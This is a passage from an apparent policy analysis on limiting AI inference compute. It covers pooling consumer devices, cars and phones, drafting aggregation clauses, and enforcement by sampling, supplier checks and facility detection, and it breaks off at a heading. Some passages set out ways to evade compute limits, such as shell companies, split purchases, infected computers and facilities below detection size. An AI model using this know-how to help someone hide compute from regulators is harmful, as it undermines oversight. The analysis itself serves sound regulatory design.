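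Engadget reports that Meta built Muse Spark Open, its open-weight model, to run across two Mac Studios. The model has a published size of 816 billion parameters, which take up 816 gigabytes at 8 bits each and so fit on two machines but not one. Generating each token requires reading 42 billion parameters, which takes about 51 milliseconds at the machines' bandwidth of 819 gigabytes a second. If the cable adds a millisecond per token, the pair can generate at most about 19 tokens a second. With the machines in different cities and a delay of 50 milliseconds each way, the limit would fall below seven.

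The second machine adds memory but no speed for a single user, because the two machines work one at a time. Pooling machines in one building lets people with modest hardware run larger models, but each reply is still only as fast as that hardware allows. To raise total output as well, the operator needs to run several conversations at once to keep every machine busy.

Engineers are extending the method to ordinary office computers. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) describes a way to divide a model in advance among PCs that have only the graphics circuits built into their Intel processors. The paper also cites an earlier test on three Jetson TX2 boards, an older version of the Jetson robot computers sold today, where each added board increased output. Because Petals, *Parallax* and the Intel system run on different hardware, the paper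 does not compare their speeds, and it is hard to judge which consumer devices work best together.

The US Air Force showed in 2010 that consumer hardware could be pooled into a supercomputer. Its Condor Cluster combined PlayStation 3 game consoles with 168 graphics processors. The Air Force's own articles give different numbers of consoles, either 1,716 (Graham, 2010) or 1,760 (Littell, 2010, *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer*). Popular Science's *Air Force Unveils Fastest Defense Supercomputer, Made of 1,760 PlayStation 3s* (2010) reports a speed of 500 trillion operations a second and a cost of about $2 million. The Air Force estimated that this was 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of an equivalent computer built from scratch.

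If Condor's speed refers to 32-bit arithmetic, as figures for the console usually did, the whole cluster had about 16,000 TPP, the same as one H100. Clusters of this kind depended on being able to install Linux on the console, which Sony ended with a software update the same year. Consoles already in a cluster kept working as long as nobody updated them.

Electricity is the main physical limit on a pool in one building. A computer with an RTX 5090 draws about 700 watts under load. A house with a 100-amp supply at 230 volts could run about thirty of them if it could get rid of the heat. Together they would have the rated speed of about 13 H100s. A pool of several hundred needs commercial premises.

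### Fleets that makers have already sold

A maker that can update the devices it has sold could also install a model on them and send it requests, without buying any hardware. Elon Musk suggested something like this for Tesla in October 2025, when he told investors that parked cars could form "a giant distributed inference fleet", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says idling Tesla cars could create massive 100-million-vehicle strong computer*. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that 100 million cars with a kilowatt of inference capability each would provide 100 gigawatts, and that the cars already have cooling and power conversion.

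The 100 gigawatts Musk speculated about would power 100 million H100s, at roughly a kilowatt per chip. But he was describing a future fleet many times larger than the number of cars Tesla has built, with a later chip than most of those cars have. EVXL's *Tesla's Parked Fleet as Global AI Network* (2025) lists bandwidth, battery wear and privacy among the objections to the idea.

Bandwidth is the weakest of these objections if each car runs a whole model, because even a mobile connection can carry the text. The car could download the model over the owner's Wi-Fi. Battery wear matters less while the car is plugged in, but owners would expect the maker to pay for the electricity. Drawing one kilowatt for ten hours a night costs $1.50 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $550 a year. Privacy could trouble the maker's customers more than the car owners, since the customers' prompts would pass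 through computers in strangers' garages.

Cars are also better suited to pooled inference than phones. A vehicle computer with 64 gigabytes of memory could hold a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter alongside its driving software, while a phone can hold a model of perhaps 7 billion parameters. The carmaker would still need to keep enough computing capacity free for the car to drive off at any moment.

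### How many devices equal 100 or 1,000 H100s

Baker and colleagues equate 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s, based on theoretical speed at 8 bits without sparsity. The gaming cards are of the same generation as the H100. At this ratio, 100 H100s equal about 300 gaming cards, and 1,000 equal about 3,000. With the newer RTX 5090, the numbers are 240 and 2,400. The second and third columns of the table below show the same calculation for other devices, based on TPP.

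Real pools need more devices, because they are not always available and do not always work at full speed:

**devices needed = devices at rated speed ÷ (share of the day available × efficiency)**

The hours and efficiencies in the table are illustrative assumptions, since nobody has measured them for such pools. Efficiency means useful output per hour of running, compared with an H100 in a data centre, after losses from heat, failed requests and less suitable software. It is lowest for phones, which slow down when they get hot.

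| Device | 100 H100s at rated speed | 1,000 H100s at rated speed | Hours a day | Efficiency | 100 H100s after losses | 1,000 H100s after losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, high-end | 4,000 | 40,000 | 8 | 45% | 27,000 | 270,000 |
| Laptop | 1,600 | 16,000 | 8 | 65% | 7,400 | 74,000 |
| Home PC with RTX 5090 | 240 | 2,400 | 12 | 75% | 640 | 6,400 |
| PC with RTX 5090, many in one building | 240 | 2,400 | 24 | 80% | 300 | 3,000 |
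| Desktop AI computer | 790 | 7,900 | 16 | 75% | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Parked car | 400 | 4,000 | 10 | 75% | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| Robot | 390 | 3,900 | 8 | 75% | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Server with eight H200s | 13 | 125 | 12 | 90% | 28 | 280 |

For most of these devices, idle time accounts for more of the loss than efficiency does. The figures for cars and robots are optimistic for running chatbots, because their computers have low memory bandwidth. Matching the bandwidth of 100 H100s would take about 1,200 cars or 1,200 robots before any losses, three times as many as the table gives.

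Even after losses, a small share of a large existing fleet could match 1,000 H100s. A carmaker with a million suitable cars on the road would need 1.3 per cent of them to take part, and a phone maker with 100 million recent phones would need fewer than one in 300. An employer with 50,000 good laptops would have the equivalent of almost 700 H100s, which its IT department could use overnight if people left their machines plugged in. All three pools could run only models that fit on a single device.

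### Where pooling pays

Gaming cards are the most attractive option for an operator who has to buy the devices. An RTX 5090 had a list price of about $2,000 at launch, so a complete computer might cost $3,500. The 300 computers needed to match 100 H100s would cost about $1 million, while the H100s would cost about $3.1 million at the 2025 price. The gaming computers draw about 210 kilowatts, compared with roughly 100 for the H100s. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference adds about $145,000 a year in electricity costs, which would take more than ten years to use up the saving on hardware. Even if the cards sold for twice their list price, the operator would save money for several years.

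The advantage is smaller for an operator who rents. Chen and colleagues use a price of $0.56 an hour for an RTX 5090, and Baker and colleagues use $2 an hour for an H100. Matching the output of one H100 takes three RTX 5090s, which cost $1.68 an hour. That is a saving of 16 per cent, which minor software problems could cancel. For models too large for the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory, the H100 is probably cheaper.

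Other devices are poor purchases. Matching the rated speed of 100 H100s would take 4,000 phones, which at $1,000 each would cost $4 million, more than the H100s. Enough desktop AI computers to do the same would cost $3.2 million at their launch price of about $4,000 each, before any losses. Robot computers look cheaper, at about $1.4 million for 390 developer kits, but matching the H100s' bandwidth would take three times as many. Second-hand phones could be a better purchase, though someone would have to maintain thousands of them. Small servers are the easiest to pool, because 13 machines with eight H200s each have the rated speed of 100 H100s and already suit the work. They cost about as much as other data-centre hardware, so the operator would gain only the exemption.

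Phones, cars and laptops become a practical threat when the operator does not have to buy them. For makers and employers, the main drawbacks would be the cost of electricity and the anger of owners or staff who had not agreed. Criminals who infect other people's computers pay for neither hardware nor electricity, and some already use them to mine cryptocurrency. Gaming PCs would be the most useful to these criminals for inference.

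Splitting a model between distant homes is almost never worthwhile. If the model fits on one device, an operator gets more from running separate copies, and if it is larger, the operator can put a few machines in the same room. The exception is a group of people who each own a modest computer, want a model that none of them could run alone, and are willing to wait for the answer. Such a group could ask a very large model a few dangerous questions, but at two tokens a second the model would take almost six days to write a million tokens.

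## Counting exempt devices together

An aggregation clause adds up one operation's devices, orders or sites and compares the total with the threshold. Without one, an operator of any size can stay exempt by using many small machines. A clause that counts too much together treats people who merely own many computers like data centre operators. A drafter has to decide whose devices to count together, over what area and period, whether the devices must be connected, and whether each country also has a ceiling.

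Four hypothetical cases can test these choices. In all of them, the threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, the figure that Scher and colleagues propose for training, and each university or student computer has 1,000 TPP.

| Case | Exempt devices | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming café chain | 40 cafés, each with 30 RTX 5090 computers | 12.7 per café; 508 in all |
| University | 3,000 computers of its own; 20,000 laptops that belong to students | 190; 1,260 |
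| Carmaker | A million cars that it has sold and can update | 253,000 |
| Shell companies | 20 companies with 35 RTX 5090s each and one hidden backer | 14.8 per company; 297 in all |

The first three have ordinary reasons for having their devices. A good clause would count those devices together only once their owners started running inference on a large scale for themselves or for paying customers. It would count the shell companies' devices together from the start.

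### Owner, controller or beneficiary

Counting devices by legal owner is easiest, because invoices and company accounts record ownership, but it gives the wrong answer in all four cases. The café chain and the university exceed the threshold although their computers only run games and office software. The carmaker owns none of the cars it has sold, so it could use the whole fleet and still have a total of zero. Each shell company stays just below the threshold.

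Tracing ownership to the parent company helps with shell companies, and American chip controls already do this for a different purpose. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips even if it operates in another country. An inference agreement could trace subsidiaries in the same way and add up their devices. The backer could still hide by paying local residents to hold the shares.

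Control means the power to decide what software a device runs. Counting devices by who controls them would cover the carmaker, but it would also assign most of the world's phones to Apple and Google, and most of its personal computers to Microsoft. Nearly all these companies use their control only to send updates, so control is a poor reason to end an exemption. But it does justify requiring a declaration, which would show who could assemble a pool quickly.

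The beneficiary is the person whose purposes the computing serves. During the day, the café computers serve the players, but if the chain rents them to a single customer overnight, that customer has 508 H100-equivalents. The cars count only when they do outside work, and the shell companies count together because one backer receives all the answers. The clause must define benefit as receiving or selling the output, or the café chain would count as the beneficiary of every game its customers pay to play. Counting by beneficiary gives sensible results in all four cases, but it requires information that invoices and company registers don't contain.

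### Area, period and network links

Counting devices by site would exempt every café, and also the shell companies if they rented separate premises. Counting by country would exempt neither, but it would exempt a carmaker that used 60 cars in each of 50 countries. Those cars would total about 15 H100-equivalents in each country but about 760 worldwide. Only a worldwide count would apply the limits to the carmaker, and it would require governments to share information about companies that operate in several countries.

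The right period depends on whether the clause counts devices in use or purchases. For a limit on speed, the relevant quantity is the computing that runs at the same time. A carmaker that used a different 50 cars each night would never have more than 13 H100-equivalents in use, but a monthly count would include 1,500 cars, or nearly 380 H100-equivalents. The clause should therefore count use on the busiest day, which would also cover a university that pooled its computers for only two weeks in the summer. Purchases need a longer period because a patient buyer can spread them out. A rolling twelve months is better than a calendar year, which would let a buyer use one year's allowance on 31 December and the next on 1 January.

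A clause could also count devices together only if a network links them. If each device in a pool holds a whole model, the devices exchange little but text, so a test based on fast cables would miss the pool. But a test that accepted any internet connection would add the students' laptops to the university's total and, read literally, group almost every computer in the world. A better test would be whether the same person or software distributes work among the devices. American regulators recently chose a similar test.

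### The American rule on remote access

The most developed aggregation clause for AI computing is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in other countries. The agency had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was outside the export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The agency said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule aims to prevent customers from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries.

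Section 744.24 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips or servers if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The National Law Review (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the threshold, as would 334 of the newer B200s or five racks of 72 B200s.

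The rule counts by beneficiary. It measures the computing that covered companies receive, not the size of the data centre, and corporate ownership determines which companies are covered. An operator with 100,000 H100s that provides 700 of them to Chinese companies is below the threshold, while a much smaller operator that provides 800 is above it. The agency also counts computing that reaches a covered company indirectly. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule extends to customers who train or provide models for such companies.

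The count covers one data centre or several "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Digital links are enough without a special cable, so two buildings in different countries could count as one. The National Law Review notes that the rule excludes data centres inside the United States because their chips have not been exported.

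The wording leaves two gaps that matter for small devices. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at the same data centre. Some of the lawyers' summaries refer to computing for covered "companies", which suggests a total of 1,000 H100s, enough to require a licence. Others, including Katten's, refer to "a" covered company, which suggests ten separate totals of 100. An aggregation clause should specify whether computing is totalled for each company or across all of them.

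The other gap arises when one customer uses several providers. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of three independent operators would have 2,100, but no operator would exceed the threshold unless their data centres were linked. An older rule, from 2023, may cover some of these arrangements. According to WilmerHale, the agency interprets it as covering any data centre where a covered company uses more than half of the computing. The customer could avoid that too by renting less than half of each of several large sites. The twenty shell companies could use the same method, each acting as an independent provider to their backer.

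### What a supplier has to know

A suppler needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that this includes awareness that the use is highly probable. To show that it lacked such knowledge, a chip seller is expected to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The agency's reason, quoted in the National Law Review, is to stop companies avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the rule presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

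This presumption is the part of the rule most worth copying. Hiding ownership normally protects the person who does it, but here a data centre that stays silent about ownership loses its supply of chips. The presumption would work for a wholesaler asked to deliver 700 gaming cards, but not for a shop that sells cards one at a time, let alone for phones.

A change of use after the sale can require a licence, so a supplier who ships without one must warn the recipient, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A covered chip also stays covered when a foreign manufacturer builds it into a larger product. Export rules often don't cover American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster reports that this allowance does not apply to these chips.

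### Objections to the rule

Lawyers have criticised the rule's legal basis more than its arithmetic. WilmerHale doubts that existing law gives the agency power over all the services it now claims to control. The agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have granted this power, but Congress has not passed it. The agency also maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited many of these rentals. The National Law Review objects that this makes the prohibition retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable.

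Other complaints concern how the rule will work. Data centres that already provide "significant" computing to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specifically define "significant", although the agency seems to mean the 12 million threshold. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) adds that nobody knows what happens to an operator who applies but receives no licence in time. The agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the aggregation method.

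Morrison Foerster also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves covered customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and some of the separation may make compliance easier. But companies will likewise arrange their networks around whatever definition of a link an agreement adopts.

### The small-order exemption that the United States abandoned

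The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, counted purchases instead of use. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it gave most countries a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 advanced chips, which a country could double through an arrangement with the US government. Small orders did not count towards the quotas. Each final recipient could receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year without a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that the rule did not limit the number of shipments within that total.

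An annual total for each recipient prevents the simplest kind of splitting, in which one buyer places seventeen orders for 100 chips and then orders more. It does little to stop a buyer from splitting purchases among several companies. Thirty companies with one secret backer could each have received the maximum, for a total of 807 million TPP, more than the quota for a whole country. Reuters reported in April 2025 that officials were considering a lower limit of about 500 H100s. The backer would then have needed a hundred companies, which would have taken more effort but worked the same way.

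China's Ministry of Commerce made the opposite criticism of the rule in January 2025, accusing the United States of obstructing other countries' normal trade with China. The complaint was about the whole rule, but it has some merit as a criticism of controls on small orders. A limit for each buyer works only if suppliers investigate buyers who have done nothing suspicious, most of them in countries that are not the target.

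The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule. Holland & Knight lists the small-order exemption among the provisions removed. As a result, there is no record of how buyers would have behaved under the exemption.

The old allowance of 1,700 H100s a year counted purchases, whereas the new threshold of 758 applies to the computing that covered companies can use at one time. WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low" because it is less than half the old allowance, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, since a recipient that bought 1,700 H100s a year would have 5,100 after three years. Among exempt devices, counting purchases is most useful for gaming cards, because an operator has to buy them, and is useless for cars, because the carmaker has already sold them to other people.

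### A ceiling for each country

The Diffusion Rule's quotas were one form of national ceiling. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips (Federal Register, 2026) sets another, limiting total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. Both apply to sales that an exporter can count. Nuclear safeguards cap the exempt material that people already hold, which is closer to what an inference agreement would need.

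The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published INFCIRC/153 in 1972 as the model for its safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paragraphs 36 and 37 both exempt nuclear material at a state's request. Paragraph 36 exempts it by use, such as gram quantities of fissionable material in the sensing parts of instruments, much as a device-class exemption would cover phones. Paragraph 37 exempts it by quantity and caps the total for the whole state. The exempt material may not at any time exceed one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, ten tonnes of natural uranium and the less depleted grades combined, twenty tonnes of more depleted uranium, and twenty tonnes of thorium. The IAEA's board may raise these limits, but only for all states alike.

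The kilogram is a weighted total. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts at its weight multiplied by its enrichment, and weaker enriched uranium at:

**counted weight = actual weight × 5 × enrichment²**

A state could therefore exempt about 1.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, or 80 kilograms enriched to 5 per cent. The two formulas give the same result at 20 per cent enrichment, so there is no sudden jump for anyone to exploit. An inference agreement could weight devices similarly, for instance by counting an H20 by its memory bandwidth as well as its arithmetic speed.

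Under paragraph 38, if a state is going to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material, safeguards must apply to the exempt material again. The equivalent for computers would be that a device loses its exemption when an operator uses it alongside a monitored data centre. This rule is sensible because it would stop a company from counting only its data centre while sending excess work to thousands of uncounted cars.

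The national ceiling transfers less well to computing. The nuclear ceiling is one kilogram, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so a state that uses its whole exemption is still far from having enough. A ceiling on computing could not be proportionally that small, because people's phones and laptops would already exceed it. States must also request each nuclear exemption, and nuclear material stays mixed once combined. A phone can join a pool and leave it within hours without its owner asking permission. A ceiling could therefore apply to known pools, but not to everything that people own.

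The IAEA let states with little nuclear material sign a protocol that suspended most reporting and inspection. In 2005 its board restored the requirement for an initial report and the agency's right to inspect, because the agency otherwise had little means of confirming that these states were still below the limits. An agreement that exempts devices from all reporting would make it similarly hard to check compliance with its aggregation clause.

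### Splitting as an offence

American law on cash reporting addresses people who split a large amount into smaller ones. Under title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 1010.311, a bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. Section 1010.313 treats several transactions as one if the bank knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and that together they bring in, or pay out, more than $10,000. The bank must combine transactions from all its American branches, but only those made on the same business day.

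A customer could avoid that count by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, or by using two banks. A separate law, section 5324 of title 31 of the United States Code, makes it a crime to structure transactions to evade the report. The regulations define structuring to include transactions on different days or at different institutions, even when none exceeds $10,000. The count can therefore be short and simple for ordinary customers, because the law against structuring covers those who exploit it. An inference agreement could also combine a short count with a ban on structuring, so that honest owners would not have to keep records for years.

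Such an offence can also hurt people who have done little wrong. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement the same year. The tax authorities later seized money from many small businesses because of the pattern of their deposits. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the money came from legal sources in about nine in ten of the cases it sampled. A café chain with 30 computers in each branch would look suspicious under a limit of 37, but 30 may be the number that fits in the rooms. The clause should require proof that someone chose the arrangement to stay below the limit.

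The larger difference is that cash passes through a bank, whose staff count it and must report it, while an owner can run a model on gaming cards without involving anyone else. Hosting companies and online markets for computing power are enough like banks to have similar duties, but they would see only the devices that people rent through them.

### One exemption for each parcel

The American customs exemption for small parcels had a rule for counting parcels together from the start, and failed mainly because it added up goods by importer. Section 321 of the Tariff Act allows the government to admit goods free of duty when collecting the duty would cost more than it is worth. The exemption covers goods worth up to $800 "imported by one person on one day", and does not apply if someone splits a single order into separate lots to qualify. Congress raised the limit from $200 to $800 in a law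 that took effect in 2016.

Online retailers then built their business around the exemption. A company could send each dress from China directly to the customer instead of importing a container of clothes and paying duty. The customer was the "one person", so a company that shipped a million parcels used a million separate exemptions without splitting any orders. The number of exempt parcels rose from fewer than 140 million in 2015 to more than 1.36 billion in 2024.

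President Trump ended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong on 2 May 2025, and suspended it for all countries on 29 August. In February 2026, after the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers he had used did not authorise many of his tariffs, he ordered the suspension to continue. Congress had already voted in July 2025 to repeal the commercial exemption from 1 July 2027, so a later president could not restore it permanently by lifting the suspension.

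The carmaker is in the same position as the retailer. If the clause counts devices by owner, a million cars with different owners have a million separate exemptions, and the company that directs them has no exemption to lose. A rule against splitting does not help, because the carmaker never split anything. It sold each car to a different person for ordinary reasons and later began to use the cars together.

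An exemption for computers would be harder to correct than the customs exemption for parcels. Customs officers can end the exemption for the next parcel that arrives without recalling goods already delivered, but exempt computers already in people's homes keep working for years. Officers can also open a parcel when it crosses the border, whereas a car or a gaming computer can begin new work without moving. Tenfold growth in nine years would therefore be a more serious failure for an inference limit than it was for customs revenue.

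### A model clause

The following draft counts devices by use and adds a wider duty to declare control. The bracketed figures are placeholders for the parties to negotiate.

1. Exempt devices count together when one person directs their inference or sells it to others. It does not matter who owns the devices, where they are or what connects them.
2. A device does not count while it only answers the person using it, or only performs the function for which its maker sold it.
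3. People who act under common direction, or for the same principal, count as one person. All agencies of a state count as one person.
4. If the devices exceed [16] H100-equivalents in total on any day, or work together with a monitored facility, the exemption ends for all of them until [90] days after the joint use stops. The resulting duties fall on the person who directs the devices, not on other people who own them.
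5. Anyone who can remotely install software on exempt devices with a total above [1,000] H100-equivalents must declare this. They must certify each year that they have complied with paragraph 4.
6. No one may divide devices, purchases or requests among people, places or periods for the purpose of staying below the limit.
7. Anyone who sells or rents out more than [5] H100-equivalents to one customer within twelve months must ask who will direct the inference. If the customer does not answer, the supplier may not supply more.

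Under this clause the café chain stays exempt while people play games, but loses the exemption if it rents out 38 of its cards at once. The university's staff can each use a model on their own computers, but a laboratory that spreads one job over 300 of them has to register. The carmaker must declare its fleet of 253,000 H100-equivalents, and loses the exemption for every car if it uses 64 or more for outside work. The twenty shell companies' combined total of 297 is far above the limit. There is no national ceiling, apart from the single total for state agencies, because a government could only estimate how much its citizens' devices were doing.

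The weakest point is the word "directs" in the first paragraph. The backer of the shell companies could send each one a file of prompts and collect the answers a day later, without the companies sharing software, premises or a network. Each company could buy its 35 cards a few at a time from ordinary shops, so no supplier would reach the limit in paragraph 7. The only evidence of common direction would then be encrypted messages and what the people involved know.

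## Enforcing the exemption without inspecting every device

Inspectors cannot visit every phone and gaming computer, and an exemption that required them to would defeat its purpose. Enforcement has to rely on chip factories, device makers, wholesalers and companies that pool devices' computing power, where a few people handle many devices or keep records of them. Electricity records and reports from staff can provide some of the missing information, and technical locks could make some kinds of pooling harder.

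### Chip factories and device makers

Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or restrict chips. Inspectors there could learn how many chips of each design leave the factory and which companies receive them. This would reveal almost nothing about individuals, since the chips don't yet have users, though chip companies would have to disclose their production volumes.

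Factory records show little about what happens to chips after the first sale. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced chips. Consumer chips are also harder to track than data-centre chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think regulators can track AI chips partly because only three companies make high-bandwidth memory and because TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Phones and gaming cards use neither this memory nor this packaging. A registry of individual phone chips would need more than a billion new entries a year, so for exempt devices, factories should report totals for each design.

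Device makers know which of their products are in use and what software they installed on them. If a carmaker sends outside work to parked cars, its servers also record every job. A regulator could therefore inspect those servers instead of the cars. To detect falsified records, inspectors could monitor what a sample of cars sends and receives.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a study of how to verify limits on training, explains why a sample can be enough: inspectors only need to catch one chip from each large operation. For devices picked at random:

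**chance of finding the pool = 1 − (1 − share of devices in the pool)^(number of devices checked)**

By the earlier estimate, 13,000 parked cars could match 1,000 H100s. If a carmaker used 13,000 cars out of a million, inspectors would need to check 230 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This assumes that a check could recognise a participating car and that the company did not know which cars the inspectors had chosen. Inspectors could draw the sample from rental cars and volunteers' cars. Finding one of 6,400 gaming computers with the same combined power, hidden among ten million in private homes, would take about 4,700 checks for the same chance, and nearly all of them would be on people who had done nothing wrong.

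Makers also hold sensitive information, such as where each car has been. A regulator needs only the number of devices that did outside work and the total hours, so the agreement should prohibit it from collecting more. Makers' records do not cover software that owners install themselves, so the records are much more useful for cars and phones than for personal computers.

### Bulk sales and pooling services

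Operators who do not already control enough devices must buy or rent them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that export agencies judge each application by the chips' specifications, the buyer's identity, the intended use and the number of chips. Wholesalers of gaming cards could ask similar questions about large orders. From the answers, a regulator would learn the buyer's name, address and stated purpose, but not what the buyer did later. Tang and Tran similarly note that the H200's licence conditions are difficult to audit once the chips are in China.

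Questions about bulk orders also miss buyers who go from shop to shop or buy second-hand. Asking about smaller purchases would catch more of them, but would create a register of everyone who owns a fast computer. Testing sellers is less intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests sting operations against chip owners who are willing to rent or sell to covert projects. An inspector could likewise ask a wholesaler for 500 gaming cards and refuse to say what they were for.

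Companies that rent out other people's idle computers know who pays, how many devices each customer uses and for how long. That is most of the information a regulator needs to apply an aggregation clause, and the companies can provide it without reading anyone's prompts. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal limit, without access to the customer's data or code. Companies that rent out idle computers could do the same.

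A customer could split the work among several services, so the services would have to report large customers to a common authority. If they reported everyone who used more than a quarter of the threshold, a customer would need more than four services to exceed the full threshold unreported. The authority would still hold a list of heavy AI users, but most people would not be on it. People who pool their own machines, for example with Petals, would not be on it either.

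### Detection by facility size

A large pool in one building may be visible from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten have made the most systematic attempt to work out how large it has to be. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden facilities. They sort the policies in eight proposed agreements by task, then consider how small a facility can become before each task fails, which they call the "enforcement breaking point".

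They conclude that as the threshold falls, finding hidden facilities is the first task to fail. The other two tasks involve chips inspectors already know about, so a lower threshold makes them more expensive but not fundamentally harder. Hidden facilities get harder to find because smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to search. Existing proposals nevertheless concentrate on what happens inside monitored facilities.

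Searchers can use records or physical signs to find hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI located the facilities for only 15 per cent of the chips, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

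The physical signs fade as a facility shrinks, as the table shows for buildings in the United States.

| H100-equivalents | Electricity | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: the chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
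| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of commercial buildings have them, and the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if nobody is hiding a facility, outsiders can mostly detect one of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. An operator could, for example, generate electricity on site so that the utility had no record of it.

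They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, which used a program by Joshua Clymer to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of these, drawing between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The result shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but an intelligence agency with better images and other sources might find much smaller sites.

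The study also excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. A building full of gaming computers should be slightly easier to find than one with equivalent H100s, because it uses more electricity. Matching 1,000 H100s takes 2,400 computers with RTX 5090s, which draw about 1.7 megawatts before cooling. But a limit of 16 H100-equivalents is 625 times smaller than the size at which detection is mostly feasible. An operator could reach that limit with 38 gaming computers, which draw 27 kilowatts, slightly more than the full electricity supply of one house.

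Small facilities matter less if regulators can track the chips. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide sites with 5,000 AI chips each, so they recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, searchers only have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began. An exemption rules out both approaches for consumer devices, because new ones would go to unmonitored buyers every day.

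### Electricity use in homes

A pool of devices scattered across private homes is hard to detect because it has no central building and its electricity use may not stand out. A computer with an RTX 5090 that runs for 12 hours a night uses about 8 kilowatt-hours, less than many electric cars take when they charge. A carmaker's pool would be even harder to detect, because each car would draw the extra electricity while it was charging anyway.

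Smart meters record a household's electricity use every half-hour or so, which is enough to show when people get up, go out and go to bed. Searching these records for pooled computers would still produce mostly false alarms. Ansari reports that programs have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements in data centres whose operators cooperated. Even if a program could recognise inference from household meters with the same accuracy, and 1,000 homes in a million belonged to a pool, it would correctly flag 950 of them and wrongly flag about 50,000 others.

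Electricity records are more useful for checking a tip about a particular address. A small office that draws 27 kilowatts day and night warrants questions, though the cause may be a cold store. Allowing access only to check such tips, and with a court's permission, would also keep most households' records private.

### Whether staff or intelligence agencies would expose a pool

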